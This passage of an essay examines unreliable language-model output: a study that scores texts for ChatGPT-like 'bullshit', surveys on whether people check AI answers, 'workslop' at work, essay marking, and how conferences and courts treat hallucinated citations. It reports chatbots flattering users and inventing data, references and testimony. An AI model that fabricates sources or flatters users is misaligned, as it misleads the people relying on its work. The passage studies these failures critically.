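The anthropologist David Graeber extended the idea from texts to whole occupations. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) he defined a bullshit job as paid work so pointless or harmful that even the employee can't justify it, but feels obliged to pretend otherwise. He described five common types, including "box tickers", who make it look as if an organisation is doing something useful, and "taskmasters", who create unnecessary work for others.

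Graeber thought these jobs were very common, and put the share of British workers who believe their job contributes nothing of value to society at over 30 percent, according to the University of Cambridge's *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*. Larger surveys suggest a much lower figure. *Alienation Is Not "Bullshit"* (Soffia, Wood and Burchell, 2022) used the European Working Conditions Survey, in which 4.8 percent of workers in the European Union in 2015 said they rarely or never felt they were doing useful work, down from 7.8 percent in 2005.

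Some of the difference comes from how the questions were worded. Graeber relied on a poll that asked whether people's jobs made a meaningful contribution to the world, and a receptionist who helps visitors all day might say no to that and still feel useful. But the European figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a third of workers secretly think their jobs are pointless. Soffia and colleagues also argue that bad management can make people feel useless, in which case the feeling is weak evidence that the job isn't needed.

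People can also do pointless jobs without being indifferent to the truth, and a health minister, whose job is essential, may make things up. Easwaran, whose account of bullshit covers acts as well as statements, agrees with only part of Graeber's classification.

In the Cambridge article, Alan Blackwell, a computer scientist at Cambridge, connects the jobs Graeber describes with chatbots. He argues that ChatGPT could easily do every part of the jobs of people who spend their working lives writing pointless reports or passing on messages. Like Hicks and colleagues, he applies Frankfurt's definition to ChatGPT's output, and he calls such systems automatic bullshit generators.

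Companies may not gain much by automating this work. The Conversation points out that producing an unnecessary document faster adds nothing to productivity. Managers may also want to keep the people who write these documents, because a large team gives its manager prestige and makes the firm look more legitimate. This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which a department can be worth having just because outsiders expect to see one.

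### A meter for bullshit

If institutions reward a certain kind of empty text, its language may make it detectable. In *The BS-meter* (2024), Trevisan, Giddens, Blackwell and a colleague tried to detect it by comparing human documents with ChatGPT's output. They collected 1,000 articles from the scientific journal Nature, then gave ChatGPT the title of a real article and the journal's instructions to authors, and asked it to write the article. The prompt didn't include the scientists' findings, so ChatGPT made up data and filled the gaps with vague scientific prose.

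The team trained two programs to tell the real articles from the imitations. One used the frequency of distinctive words, and the other used the contexts in which words appear. Both did so perfectly. The researchers then ran the programs on other kinds of text and recorded how confident each was in its choice. If $c$ is a program's confidence, the score is

$$s = \begin{cases} a - b\log(1-c) & \text{if the text is more like ChatGPT's} \\ a + b\log(1-c) & \text{if it is more like Nature's} \end{cases}$$

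where $a$ and $b$ are constants that set the scale. The logarithm is negative, so greater confidence pushes the score up for text like ChatGPT's and down for text like Nature's. Going from 90 to 99 percent confidence moves the score as far as going from 99 to 99.9. The team averaged the two programs' scores and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 50 means that a text is equally similar to both.

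They first tested George Orwell's complaint that political writing is uninformative compared with ordinary speech. They compared 45 manifestos that British parties published between 1945 and 2005 with 45 transcripts of everyday speech, including lessons, lectures and casual conversations. The manifestos scored 49.36 on average and the speech 9.40, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The second test compared 50 texts linked to Graeber's five types of bullshit job with 50 contrasting texts. The first group averaged 52.47 and the second 28.87.

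| Graeber's type | Texts linked to it | Score | Contrasting texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flunkies | Biographies of chief executives | 54.96 | Historical biographies of engineers | 13.28 |
| Goons | Corporate mission statements | 62.43 | Texts from whistleblowers, public health educators and human rights services | 40.22 |
| Duct tapers | Policies on delays, complaints and refunds, and model apologies | 42.50 | Practical instructions for repairs and building | 31.08 |
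| Box tickers | Texts by or about prize-winning compliance officers | 24.38 | Writing by farmers, chefs, builders and nurses | 20.71 |
| Taskmasters | Statements and blogs by leadership gurus | 47.16 | Job descriptions for building, cooking and laundry work | 25.14 |

With ten texts in each cell, the table's columns average 46.3 and 26.1, which doesn't match the overall averages of 52.47 and 28.87. A misprint in the box tickers' row could explain both gaps if the true scores there were about 55 and 35. With or without a misprint, every type of bullshit job scored above its contrast, though for duct tapers the difference could easily be chance.

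Mission statements scored highest, as one would expect if the meter detects empty institutional prose, but it may not detect indifference to truth. The real articles and the imitations differed in authorship and style as well as truthfulness, and the programs could use any of these differences. An early version recognised Nature articles by the word "fig", from their references to figures, until the team removed the word. Subtler clues may have gone unnoticed.

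The choice of samples makes the problem worse. Manifestos are polished prose about policy, while the speech came from transcripts of people talking. The team left out political meetings, which would have helped to separate the effect of politics from that of writing. Councillors' speeches would have supported Orwell if they had scored like manifestos, but if they had scored like other speech, the manifestos' higher score would probably have come from their formal style. The second test has a similar weakness, because a chief executive's biography is usually more abstract and promotional than a job description for a laundry worker, regardless of who wrote it or how accurate it is.

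Style seems to explain some of the scores better than concern for truth does. The researchers chose texts from whistleblowers and human rights services because these groups report the truth against opposition, yet the texts scored 40.22, almost as high as the corporate policies on delays and refunds. Casual conversation scored very low, but it is full of exaggeration and half-meant remarks, so it probably doesn't resemble a Nature article in its precision. The programs had to place every text between two kinds of scientific writing, and a rambling transcript may have scored low simply because it lacks the smoothness of ChatGPT's prose.

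Trevisan and colleagues conclude that ordinary people speak like scientists while politicians talk like ChatGPT. The manifestos' average of 49.36 doesn't support the claim about politicians, because it lies almost exactly halfway between ChatGPT and Nature. An average near 50 could also mean that one program confidently chose ChatGPT and the other confidently chose Nature.

Three of the practical instructions also scored high: a car insurer's guide to changing oil, a building supplier's guide to building a wall, and a private clinic's first aid advice. Trevisan and colleagues suggest that the publishers' commercial motives made these poor examples of plain writing, and an AI detector gave an 84 percent probability that a model had written the wall guide. But the oil guide may be correct, and it is easy to find a motive after seeing the score.

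The researchers acknowledge that the meter detects patterns of language, "not necessarily what language-game this reflects." It may still be a useful measure of a certain official style, and its results suggest that some institutions produced text with features of ChatGPT's prose decades before ChatGPT existed. Researchers could test whether it measures anything more by asking people to write reports in the same house style, giving half of them time to check the facts and the other half no chance to look anything up. If both sets of reports got the same scores, the meter would be responding to style.

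## Why do people accept unreliable text from a model?

A language model can take seconds to write a report or statement that an institution asks for, and people often accept the text unchanged. They may not notice the errors, or they may know that some of it is probably wrong and decide that it is good enough. In other cases, the text may only have to exist or look right, so its errors don't matter to the person who asked for it.

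Warnings may help people who miss errors, and faster ways to check the text may help people who already expect errors. Neither helps much when a document is produced only to meet a requirement.

### Errors that readers miss

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that when an answer sounds right, users assume it is right. Experiments support part of this. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without the model's explanations and then with them. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. Practice may account for some of the extra confidence, and the task did not test whether people could spot a false statement. Still, the fluent explanations seem to have made people feel much better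 informed than they were.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review research on people who use AI advice to get something done. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their main table examine reliance, but only six also examine verification and only two examine scepticism. This makes it hard to show that people fail to notice errors, because a record of the decision alone doesn't show whether someone who acted on a wrong answer saw nothing suspicious or had doubts and didn't follow them up.

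The review shows that presentation matters. In one experiment, adding an explanation made people rely more on an answer whether it was right or wrong, while adding sources made them rely less on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. In another experiment, people choosing between cars were more satisfied with a search tool based on a language model than with ordinary search, even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

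General warnings have little effect. When medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, the standard notice that it can make mistakes didn't change how they took its advice. A larger experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that flattered them. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first stated that they were talking to an AI, the second stated that the AI was sycophantic, and the third added what effect this could have.

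In an experiment on flattery in chatbots' personal advice, a plain AI label had no measurable effect. Two stronger labels made people see the chatbot as less objective but had little effect on how much its advice influenced them. The strongest label lowered ratings of the chatbot's answers by 0.14 standard deviations, just under the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. People might respond differently to a warning about false facts than to one about flattery.

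More specific information seems to work better. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people caught more errors after reading about where a particular system tends to fail.

### Errors that people expect

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and 2 percent said it never does. Users and non-users gave similar answers.

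The team also showed people possible notices and let them highlight the phrases they found helpful or unhelpful. For "Verify the results", four people marked the phrase as helpful for every one who marked it as unhelpful. For "AI can make mistakes", the ratio was 1.5 to one. People apparently find advice on what to do more helpful than a reminder of something they already know, but they may not follow the advice.

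Of the 890 people who gave a relevant answer to an open-ended question about whether they check a model's output, 75 percent said they check at least sometimes and 13 percent said they always do. Some may have exaggerated, since checking sounds responsible. Those who didn't check said that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking would defeat the purpose of using something quick.

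Not checking can be reasonable. Suppose an answer is wrong with probability $p$, a check would catch the error with probability $d$, and an uncaught error would cost the user $L$. If the check itself costs $c$, it is worth doing only when

$$p\,d\,L > c$$

A joke in a birthday card isn't worth checking, because $L$ is close to zero. For the doctor's references on bell-ringers, $p$ is about one in three. Looking up a DOI takes perhaps a minute and nearly always exposes an invented article, so the doctor should check whenever an invented reference would cause more than about three minutes of trouble.

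People seem to weigh their risks roughly this way. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, collected accounts from 192 users and found that hallucinations didn't make them distrust models in general. Their trust depended on the situation, including how much was at stake. Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, followed eight master's students for seven months as they used models in internships and other professional work. The students gradually adjusted their expectations and working habits to what the models could do.

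But people have to estimate $p$, and many do so from how the answer looks. In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11 percent of respondents said they check when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they know. They point out that such people will skip the check when the only errors are hard to spot. So a user who expects a model to make errors can still miss one in a particular answer.

### People who have already caught a chatbot out

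*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, by Zhan, Xu and colleagues, examines what people do after a model gives them a misleading answer. "Banal deception" is the media scholar Simone Natale's term for deception that works through people's ordinary habits of mind and needs no intention to deceive. The team surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and reported receiving deceptive answers from it. After receiving such answers, 54.1 percent continued to use it as before, 38.6 percent used it less and 7.3 percent stopped.

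These people must have known about the problem, so the result is good evidence that many users tolerate errors they know about. It probably overstates how many, because the survey excluded anyone who had given up ChatGPT more than six months earlier. The misleading answers were also often mild. The most common complaint, from 54 percent, was oversimplification, which people also accept from newspapers. Only 16 percent reported made-up stories.

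In Zhan and colleagues' survey, only 8.6 percent of participants always verified ChatGPT's answers. They tended to reduce their use, while those who sometimes verified answers tended to keep using it. This makes sense if people use ChatGPT to save time, since checking every answer takes up the time saved. In 12 follow-up interviews, some people said they came to trust ChatGPT more once they saw what it was good for. Kelley and colleagues similarly found that the odds of highly trusting AI's answers were 21 times higher among people who thought it very or extremely useful than among those who thought it not useful. Neither survey shows whether trust or perceived usefulness comes first, but people may be assuming that AI's answers are accurate because they find it helpful.

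Ratings on a scale developed by Müller and colleagues suggest that users distinguish several kinds of unreliability. They had 193 people write prompts intended to provoke hallucinations and rate the answers from −1 to 1. Factual accuracy scored 0.34, the reliability of sources 0.18 and honest presentation 0.09. Participants were more satisfied with the claims themselves than with how the answers supported and presented them. Nobody established which answers were correct, so the higher score for accuracy may partly reflect errors that participants missed.

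### What happens when researchers change the expectation

People who expect errors differ from others in many ways, so surveys can't isolate the effect of expecting errors. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, varied the expectation directly. They gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the actual model for a third of the people, a better model for another third, and a worse one for the rest.

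The description affected ratings before anyone had typed a word. On a seven-point scale of perceived intelligence, people who expected a better model than they would get averaged 5.46, and people who expected a worse one averaged 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. This is more striking than it sounds, because the people with inflated expectations were on average using weaker models. (Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.)

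How much people's ratings changed depended on whether the model had met their expectations and how capable they felt using it, but not detectably on the quality of their results. Someone who expects little may therefore be content with mediocre text, though in this study people with low expectations still gave lower final ratings than people who expected more.

Expectations also changed how people worked on one task, making up funny phrases from sets of initials. People who thought they had a better model stayed closer to its wording. Their submissions scored 0.32 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for people who thought they had a worse one. The quality of the phrases depended on which model people actually used, and the description had no clear effect on it. But GPT-5 rated the quality, and its ratings agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as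 weakly with each other.

Another task was to write a message applying for a sales job. The message had to mention the job description, address "Dr. Rogers" and be signed "J. Doe". People in all three groups submitted something very close to the model's draft, which Morabito and colleagues attribute to the draft already meeting the requirements. When a text must meet set requirements, people may accept a model's draft almost word for word, whether they think the program is good or bad.

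None of the tasks involved looking for false statements, so the experiment shows how expected ability affects ratings and copying, not whether people tolerate known errors. "Expected" here also means that participants predicted the quality of the text. The researchers didn't vary whether anyone required the text or planned to read it.

### Text that only has to look finished

"Workslop" is AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. The word comes from a survey by BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. They questioned 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States in August and September 2025. (The text of *BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”* gives 1,004, but a footnote to its own chart gives 1,150, as do the later publications.)

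Forty percent of respondents said they had received workslop in the past month, and 53 percent admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues might qualify. The second figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes everyone who gave an answer above zero when asked how much of that work was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. Few people could honestly answer "none" about work they had written themselves. It is harder to excuse the roughly one in ten who put the share at half or more.

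Respondents estimated that they spent 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each incident, about 20 minutes more than the sender would have needed to do the work properly. If so, the sender saves up to an hour and a half and the recipient loses nearly two. In the rule for checking, $L$ is small for the sender because someone else has to deal with the errors, so even a perfectly well-informed sender may still send the document.

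Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026), in *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, blame management. Forty-one percent of the employees said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving detailed instructions. One executive complained that their company valued the quantity of AI use above its quality. Under this kind of pressure, a document can show that its author has complied, whatever its content. Such a document resembles the plans and forecasts that organisations keep for appearances, except that its audience is the author's own boss.

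The survey is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. Niederhoffer and colleagues write that trust within a team "reduced workslop by 61%", but they measured trust and workslop at the same time and changed neither. Workslop could also reduce trust, since their respondents lost trust in colleagues who sent it to them. They also report that people who feel competent and in control of AI tools are half as likely to produce workslop. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* presents both findings as reasons to develop employees' trust and mindset, then offers the company's platform for that purpose. The findings could still be true, but this commercial interest is a reason for another team to try to replicate them.

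People who ask for a report or a set of slides don't necessarily accept an empty one. Of those who received workslop, 54 percent were annoyed, 46 percent frustrated and 22 percent offended. Forty-two percent thought the sender less trustworthy, and 32 percent were less inclined to work with that person again.

People can be annoyed by poor AI-generated text and still not object to it. In *AI promised to revolutionize productivity. Instead, ‘workslop’ is a giant time suck*, MacLellan (2025) quotes a project manager who received such work from her supervisor. The project manager felt uncomfortable confronting her supervisor, so she redid the work herself. The supervisor could easily have concluded that the document was fine.

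The survey also misses readers who are content with what they receive. A manager who files a report unread, or a funder who only checks that a box has been filled in, has no reason to call the text workslop. Most of the respondents who complained had tried to use what they received.

In *LLMs as a form of self-defence against bureaucratic platformisation*, Carrigan (2026) describes using a language model to reformat material for organisations where Carrigan had volunteered. The organisations wanted the material copied by hand from one format into another to suit their systems, and the model did it in two minutes. Carrigan calls this "bureaucratic self-defence" against organisations that pass their administrative work on to others, but admits to having been rude to staff who hadn't chosen the system. This is one person's reflection, and the model had little to make up because the material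 already existed. But someone who resents a form enough to hand it to a model may not read the result very closely, and the next form may require information that the model has to invent.

### When the reader is also a model

Text only has to look right when its reader judges it by appearance, and that reader can be another program. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a personnel officer and write emails about awkward situations. In one, they have to refuse a new engineer a private office without spoiling his enthusiasm for the job. GPT-4o played the recipients and decided whether each email succeeded.

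People's emails passed 23.5 percent of the time. Emails from the two best models, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, passed 48 and 54 percent of the time, while weaker models did about as well as people. Nearly all the models' emails were formal and sympathetic, while people's emails varied much more. A person's email often did much better after a model rewrote it. In the private office scenario, emails that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote themselves passed about 40 percent of the time, while human emails they rewrote nearly always passed.

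The models' emails were also longer, which model judges tend to favour, and their advantage shrank when the team controlled for length. When the team compared ten judges, the weaker ones favoured emails that reminded the engineer of his pay rise, while the stronger ones favoured subtler messages and agreed with each other more. No human recipients took part, so the study doesn't show that employees would prefer the models' emails. It does suggest that if companies use models to read and sort email, people will have a reason to use models to write it, whether or not the emails would satisfy a human reader.

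No published experiment seems to have tested the third explanation directly. Such a test would give people the same flawed report and tell half of them that it is only for the file and the other half that they will have to act on it. Nguyen and colleagues varied who wrote the text, and the surveys by Kelley, Zhan and BetterUp's researchers varied nothing. Only the warning experiments and the one by Morabito and colleagues changed what people expected, and in both cases the expectation was a prediction about the system. Petrocelli's study of the politician Jim varied the obligation to produce text, but it tested writers, not readers.

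### Universities

An essay is expected text that someone is supposed to read. In *Bullshit universities*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) fear that people will stop reading essays. Others have summarized their charge as institutional indifference to truth. Like Hicks and colleagues, Sparrow and Flenady hold that a model's output is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, but much of their case concerns what universities did before they had such models.

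As classes grew and funding per student fell, they argue, teaching and assessment became more standardised. Many students hand in a patchwork of lightly rewritten sources that avoids any controversial claim. Markers treat good writing as a sign of understanding and seldom tell a student that something in the essay is untrue, so a program that writes well can satisfy them. *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023) had already complained that grammatical bullshit is often enough to pass introductory courses. Its author learned this from a bright student who passed the weekly quizzes without doing the reading. *Scholarslop* (2025) extends the charge to administrators, who it says need only plausible-sounding arguments and proposals.

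Sparrow and Flenady expect automatic marking to make matters worse because of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer that usually works. They predict that if a program's grades are mostly sensible, teachers will stop reading the essays, although the university will still hold them responsible for the marks. Students who know this will see no reason to write the essays themselves, and machines will end up marking other machines' work. Automation bias is well known from other kinds of automation, but Sparrow and Flenady don't measure how often markers overlook false claims now, or how quickly they would stop checking.

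In *Cut the bullshit*, Flenady and Sparrow (2025) call it perverse to rely on students to check what the program tells them, because students then have to answer for claims they can't yet assess. This objection is strong when checking takes expertise. A beginner's $d$ in the rule for checking is low, so a check takes effort and catches little. The objection is weaker for claims that need no expertise to check, such as whether an article exists, which a first-year student can find out as easily as a professor can.

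*The intellectual bankruptcy of anti-AI academic alarmism* replies that *Bullshit universities* idealises the relationship between teacher and student and ignores how large and impersonal real universities are. This is unfair, because *Bullshit universities* describes those conditions in detail. But the reply does raise a problem for the alternative that *Bullshit universities* proposes, since universities would have to pay for smaller classes and devoted teachers.

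Routledge thinks the word "bullshit" does harm in education. He is answering Hicks and colleagues, but his argument also applies to Sparrow and Flenady. He thinks the word helps prohibitionists, who want to ban AI from assessed work and catch those who use it, and diversionists, who want tasks that AI can't do or a return to supervised exams. Routledge sides with a third group, who bring AI into teaching, train students to question its output, and use it as a tutor or debating partner.

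There is good evidence that bans on generative AI fail. In a 2025 survey, 88 percent of undergraduates said they had used it for an assessment, up from 53 percent a year earlier. When researchers at the University of Reading submitted AI-written coursework on a range of courses, markers failed to detect 94 percent of it, and its grades were about half a class higher than the average student's. This is also some of the best evidence that readers don't notice unreliable text, because the markers were doing their normal jobs. However, they failed to notice who had written the work, and the grades don't measure how much of it was false.

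These figures cover what students do and what markers catch, so they don't show that the word "bullshit" harms teaching. Showing that would require comparing courses or students that differ in the term they use. A university can call the output bullshit and still teach people to handle it. Sparrow and Flenady recommend teaching students to use AI, though in separate study-skills units rather than in every subject. Their real disagreement with Routledge is over whether a program should help teach philosophy or history, and renaming its errors wouldn't settle that.

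A university that provides a chatbot may make its students less careful. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) hypothesizes that people will notice fewer hallucinations in a chatbot that carries their university's name, especially if the only warning is on the login page. The experiment by Morabito and colleagues gives some reason to take this seriously, since a single page of description changed what people thought of a model after they had used it.

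Routledge largely agrees with Sparrow and Flenady on why students hand in such text. He describes standardised, impersonal assignments for anonymous students on large courses, and asks why so many people who have invested heavily in studying would rather not do the work. He wants assignments that students care about enough to write themselves. Sparrow and Flenady want classes small enough for a teacher to take each student's claims seriously, which includes telling some students that they are wrong.

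## When do institutions refuse fabricated text?

Institutions respond very differently to the same error, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. One AI conference seems to have kept papers with such references, another rejected papers that had them, and judges have fined lawyers for them.

### Two AI conferences

In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, published a scan of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a prestigious AI conference. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists 100 false citations in 51 or 53 papers (it gives both numbers). Thirteen of them were in one paper about measuring uncertainty in language models. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. Some of the false citations were easy to spot, such as one that credited a real title to "John Doe and Jane Smith" and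 another that listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

NeurIPS's 2025 policy already covered this. It let authors use language models but held them responsible for every reference. Its examples of violations included using generated references without checking that they were correct, real and appropriate. The organisers reserved the right to revoke a paper's publication status for this, but did not promise to do so.

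*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the NeurIPS board's full response to Fortune. The board said that determining the implications would take much more work, and that even if 1.1 percent of papers had incorrect references because of language models, their content was "not necessarily invalidated". An author might, for example, have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference. There seem to be no public reports of NeurIPS revoking any of the papers.

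The board's explanation probably covers some of the cases. But *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classes 66 of the 100 citations as wholly invented. Only 27 mix real and false details, as one would expect if a model had garbled a genuine reference. Ansari sorted the citations alone, using GPTZero's notes, which suggest a possible original for some of the stranger ones.

It is often hard to tell where a false reference came from. Ansari found one of the hundred in an earlier preprint and suggests that a model learned it from there in training. But the preprint's title is so close to the NeurIPS paper's that the preprint looks like a draft of the same work, and the authors may have carried the error over from it.

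ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, was stricter. During final checks, its program chairs found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Software flagged the suspicious references, and senior organisers confirmed that the cited work did not exist. The chairs then rejected the papers, though they knew some authors might already have made travel plans.

The chairs argued that a citation is "a formal assertion of a relationship between works", so a fabricated one compromises the whole document. It can also spread when later authors copy it. The chairs did not distinguish between references made up by a person and those made up by a model, because in both cases the authors should have confirmed that the source existed and was relevant. They relied on ACL's ethics policy, under which all authors are accountable for every aspect of the work. ACL's executive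 later decided that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so the authors lost their acceptance but could submit the work again.

The NeurIPS board asked whether the results could still be right, and they could, since a sound proof stays sound whatever the reference list contains. The ACL chairs asked instead whether the authors had vouched for something false, and they had. Accepting both answers doesn't settle which matters more for publication.

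Timing may explain the conferences' different responses as much as their reasoning does. ACL's chairs found the fabricated references before the papers came out, so they only had to leave those papers out. NeurIPS would have had to withdraw work that researchers had already presented, after a report from a company with a product to sell. The ACL statement does not mention older papers, although *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with a fabricated reference at ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025. If those papers stay in the proceedings, ACL and NeurIPS differ less than their statements suggest.

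### Are references evidence or a formality?

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica replies sharply to the board's statement, arguing that a conference should treat an invented reference like an invented experimental result. Authors cite earlier work to support their claims, so it doesn't matter how many references are false or how sound the rest of the paper is. Authors who don't check a model's references either don't know that models make them up or don't care enough about getting the facts right, and machine learning researchers can hardly claim not to know.

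Jessica also describes an innocent case. A friend, rushing to meet a deadline, asked a model to fix the formatting of a correct list of references. The model added a paper that didn't exist, listing the friend as co-author alongside some famous researchers. The friend had clearly cared about the references at some point, so a single false one is weak evidence of the authors' attitude. Jessica accepts that such accidents happen and doesn't much mind whether NeurIPS lets the 2025 authors correct their papers, but complains that the board missed a chance to say it would not tolerate this in future.

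One commenter suggests that many authors see citations as a formality. In health research, for example, authors are expected to explain why a disease is bad by citing a study of how common it is. The commenter would reconsider which statements need a citation, and judge a false citation by how much depended on it. This standard is reasonable. On this view, some references are just expected text. Another commenter replies that if the references don't matter, the authors shouldn't include them.

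### Checking every reference

Later conferences have tightened their rules. NeurIPS's new handbook (2026) states that hallucinated citations violate its code of conduct. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* warns that papers with hallucinated citations may be rejected without review, and that all their authors may be unable to submit to the conference. According to the software company Paperpal, EMNLP rejected 258 submissions in 2026, though its rules also cover other offences, such as splitting one piece of work into several thin papers. EACL will use GPTZero's program to check every reference in every paper for its 2027 conference, and may reject a paper over a single unverifiable reference.

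Cost is not much of an obstacle to checking references. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a free program that looks up each reference in several databases and then searches the web for those it can't find. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 would cost a little over 200 dollars, not counting people's time to review the results.

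They found that about one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong. That would be roughly 260 papers, about five times as many as GPTZero listed.

A rule that punishes a single bad reference needs a very accurate check. GPTZero says its tool is more than 99 percent accurate. Suppose that it wrongly flagged one real reference in a hundred. The chance that an honest paper with 50 references would have at least one flagged is then

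$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

A reference that can't be verified may still exist, so it matters that senior members of EACL's committee will examine each flagged entry. Even they may struggle to verify an old report or an obscure book. GPTZero has a commercial interest in strict rules. It publicised the false citations at NeurIPS, and it checks references for the conferences EMNLP, EACL and ICLR.

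### Courts

Judges have been less forgiving than the NeurIPS board. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Nadia Hicks (2026) quotes the ruling in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, a guide for the Free Law Project. Unlike a mathematical proof, a legal argument often depends on the decisions it cites, so it can fail without them.

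Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill (2026), a legal software company, reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. The database gained about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee has counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

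These numbers show how often courts catch the problem, not how often it occurs. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database doesn't cover all fake citations or all AI use in court filings. It includes a case only if someone notices the false material and a court addresses it in a decision, so growing awareness could explain some of the increase. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, many of whom can't get a lawyer.

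The penalties vary widely. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York case in which a federal judge ended the proceedings as a sanction and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which the court discovered the false citations itself. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

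A lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario's costs, the highest such amount in Canada according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Clients can face worse consequences than lawyers. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing that included police testimony ChatGPT had invented.

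Like the ACL chairs, courts can punish a false reference without knowing who or what made it up. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a criminal appeal whose brief cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted not checking enough and couldn't explain the citations, but denied using generative AI to write that part. The court did not decide whether AI was used, since lawyers have to verify their sources either way. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) points out that one tracker of AI failures listed the case anyway, which is a reason to be careful with such counts.

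The Nebraska court removed the false citations and the arguments that relied on them, left the rest of the brief in place, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. A conference could similarly require authors to withdraw every claim that relied on an invented source. This would account for the commenter's point about how much depends on a citation, without treating the error as harmless.

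Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's rules that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist. Lawyers can't meet this duty just by using a specialised tool, because even legal research systems that retrieve real documents had hallucination rates of 17 to 33 percent in a 2025 article the library cites.

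### A refunded report

Governments have also received invented references in reports they paid for. In 2025 Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report to the Australian government. Ansari puts the refund at 98,000 dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed the false references after the government published the report. Deloitte corrected them, and the government said the recommendations had not changed.

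Like the NeurIPS board, the government separated the conclusions from the references, but it had paid for the work and could ask for money back. Ansari also mentions the American government's MAHA ("Make America Healthy Again") report, which officials corrected after fabricated citations turned up in it. That government had written the report itself, so there was no supplier to give a refund.

### The botshit framework

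*Beware of Botshit*, by Hannigan, McCarthy and Spicer, is a guide for managers and professionals who want to use chatbots without passing on their errors. It defines botshit as hallucinated content that a person uncritically uses for a task. By this definition, the invented article on bell-ringers starts as a hallucination and becomes botshit when the doctor puts it into the grant application without checking it.

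They recommend asking two questions about any task: how important it is that the output is true, and how easily someone can verify it. The answers give four modes of working, each with its own main risk.

| Truth of the answer | Checking | Mode | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crucial | Hard | Authenticated | Planning a large investment in a new industry | Miscalibration |
| Crucial | Easy | Automated | Pre-approving bank loans | Routinisation |
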